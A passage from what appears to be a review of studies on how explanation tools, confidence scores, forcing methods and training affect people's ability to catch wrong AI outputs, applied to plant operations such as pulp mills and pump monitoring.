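| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat about own reasons | Language model |
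|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Adopted the AI's correct answer after a wrong first one | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The second row, which is the one that matters for oversight, shows that people without explanations kept their correct answer more than half the time. People with any of the explanation tools did so significantly less often, and those with the language model did so least often. The people who talked to the language model were also significantly worse at naming the features the AI relied on. These differences did not show up in overall accuracy, because the extra errors from following wrong answers roughly equalled the errors avoided by following right ones. Where following a wrong output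 does more harm than rejecting a correct one, the explanations would have made the results worse.

The dashboard had already halved the share of people who stood by a correct answer, so the chat format was only part of the problem. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. It is unclear how far this applies to experts. People with no experience of lending have little basis for questioning a confident answer, but an operator who has worked at the same digester for twenty years may be harder to talk out of a correct judgement.

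### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing methods make people think before they accept an answer. The simplest hides the AI's output until the person has recorded a judgement. Others impose a waiting time or show the output only on request. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, such methods reduced overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

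In the loan experiment, all 306 people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, but many still gave up a correct one after reading explanations. Reminding them of their own reasons in the chat made no significant difference. Because every group decided first, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without that step.

Deciding first also takes time. If a technician needs three minutes to form her own view of an alert, 40 alerts take two hours of a shift. A plant could limit the requirement to expensive or dangerous decisions, or to a random sample of alerts. It could then use the recorded first answers to measure how often staff were right when the model was wrong, and whether they kept their answer. The method works only where people can judge a case unaided, as the pulp-mill operators did when they predicted Kappa from their usual sensors. Nobody can scan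 four hundred signals for every alert.

### Training

He and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that a tutorial about an AI system's limitations reduced overreliance. This counts somewhat against Green's doubt that training can overcome automation bias, although the experimental effect may not last through months of mostly correct alerts.

None of the experiments in this section separately tested teaching people to read attribution charts. Bove and colleagues gave some participants an introduction explaining how to read the scores, but combined it with the expert's notes and the card about gender, so its own effect is unknown. Such instruction may help little. Many business researchers who published papers using SHAP or LIME misinterpreted the results, and the Strathclyde thesis also contains misinterpretations, although its author had worked with SHAP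 for years.

Staff might therefore learn more from the model's past mistakes than from a lesson on Shapley values. A plant could show technicians 20 old alerts, some of them wrong, let them judge each one, and then tell them what the crew found when it opened the machine. The exercise would teach them where the model tends to fail and measure how well they detect its errors.

### Confidence scores and out-of-range warnings

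A display can also show how far to rely on an output without giving reasons for it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked first with an AI's suggestions alone and then with an added aid. Those who saw the AI's confidence level followed correct suggestions more and wrong ones less. Detailed reasoning and feedback from other people left reliance largely unchanged. In the 2020 income experiment, people also used confidence scores to decide when to rely on the AI, but their decisions were no more accurate.

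Confidence scores are least dependable when conditions fall outside the range of the model's training data. Suppose the pump model consists of decision trees, its training data contained no vibration reading above 8 millimetres per second, and its highest vibration threshold is 7. A reading of 20 then gets the same score and the same confidence as a reading of 8.

A separate check can compare the inputs with the training data and issue a warning. Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing this warning before any explanatory text, so that the text cannot downplay it, but they did not test this. A simple check that flags every reading outside the middle 98% of past values would, for a model with 400 sensors, flag eight of them on average at any normal moment. It may also miss unusual combinations, such as summer-level electricity use in January, because that level is normal over the year as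 a whole. Hotelling's T², the process-monitoring statistic described earlier, takes such combinations into account.

Operators must also be able to understand the warning. Operators at Boliden had trouble with the uncertainty bands on their forecasts, so a sentence such as "The model was not trained on this raw material" may work better than a shaded area.

### Which aids help people catch errors

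The aids fall into three groups by what experiments with people have found:

| Aid | Catching wrong outputs | Understanding and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | Better than with the most similar examples | No significant change in satisfaction |
| Tutorial on the AI's limits | Less overreliance | – |
| Deciding first and similar methods | Less overreliance | Lower ratings |
| Confidence level | Less reliance on wrong suggestions | – |
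| Added context | Not tested | Higher satisfaction, understanding uncertain |
| Text from a knowledge graph | Not tested | Medium to high ratings |
| Dashboard or chat with explanations | More overreliance | Some measures of trust higher, except with the language model |

The aids in the first four rows give people a reason to question an output or a standard to compare it with. The context, text and chat aids mostly elaborate on the output, which can make it more convincing whether or not it is right.

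No plant staff took part in any of these experiments. Swedish pulp-mill operators have tried displays of past cases and a mock-up of what-if forecasts and liked both, but nobody in those trials counted how many wrong forecasts the operators caught. Researchers still need to run plant trials of the aids with the best evidence for catching errors, and to test how well operators catch wrong outputs with the aids they liked.
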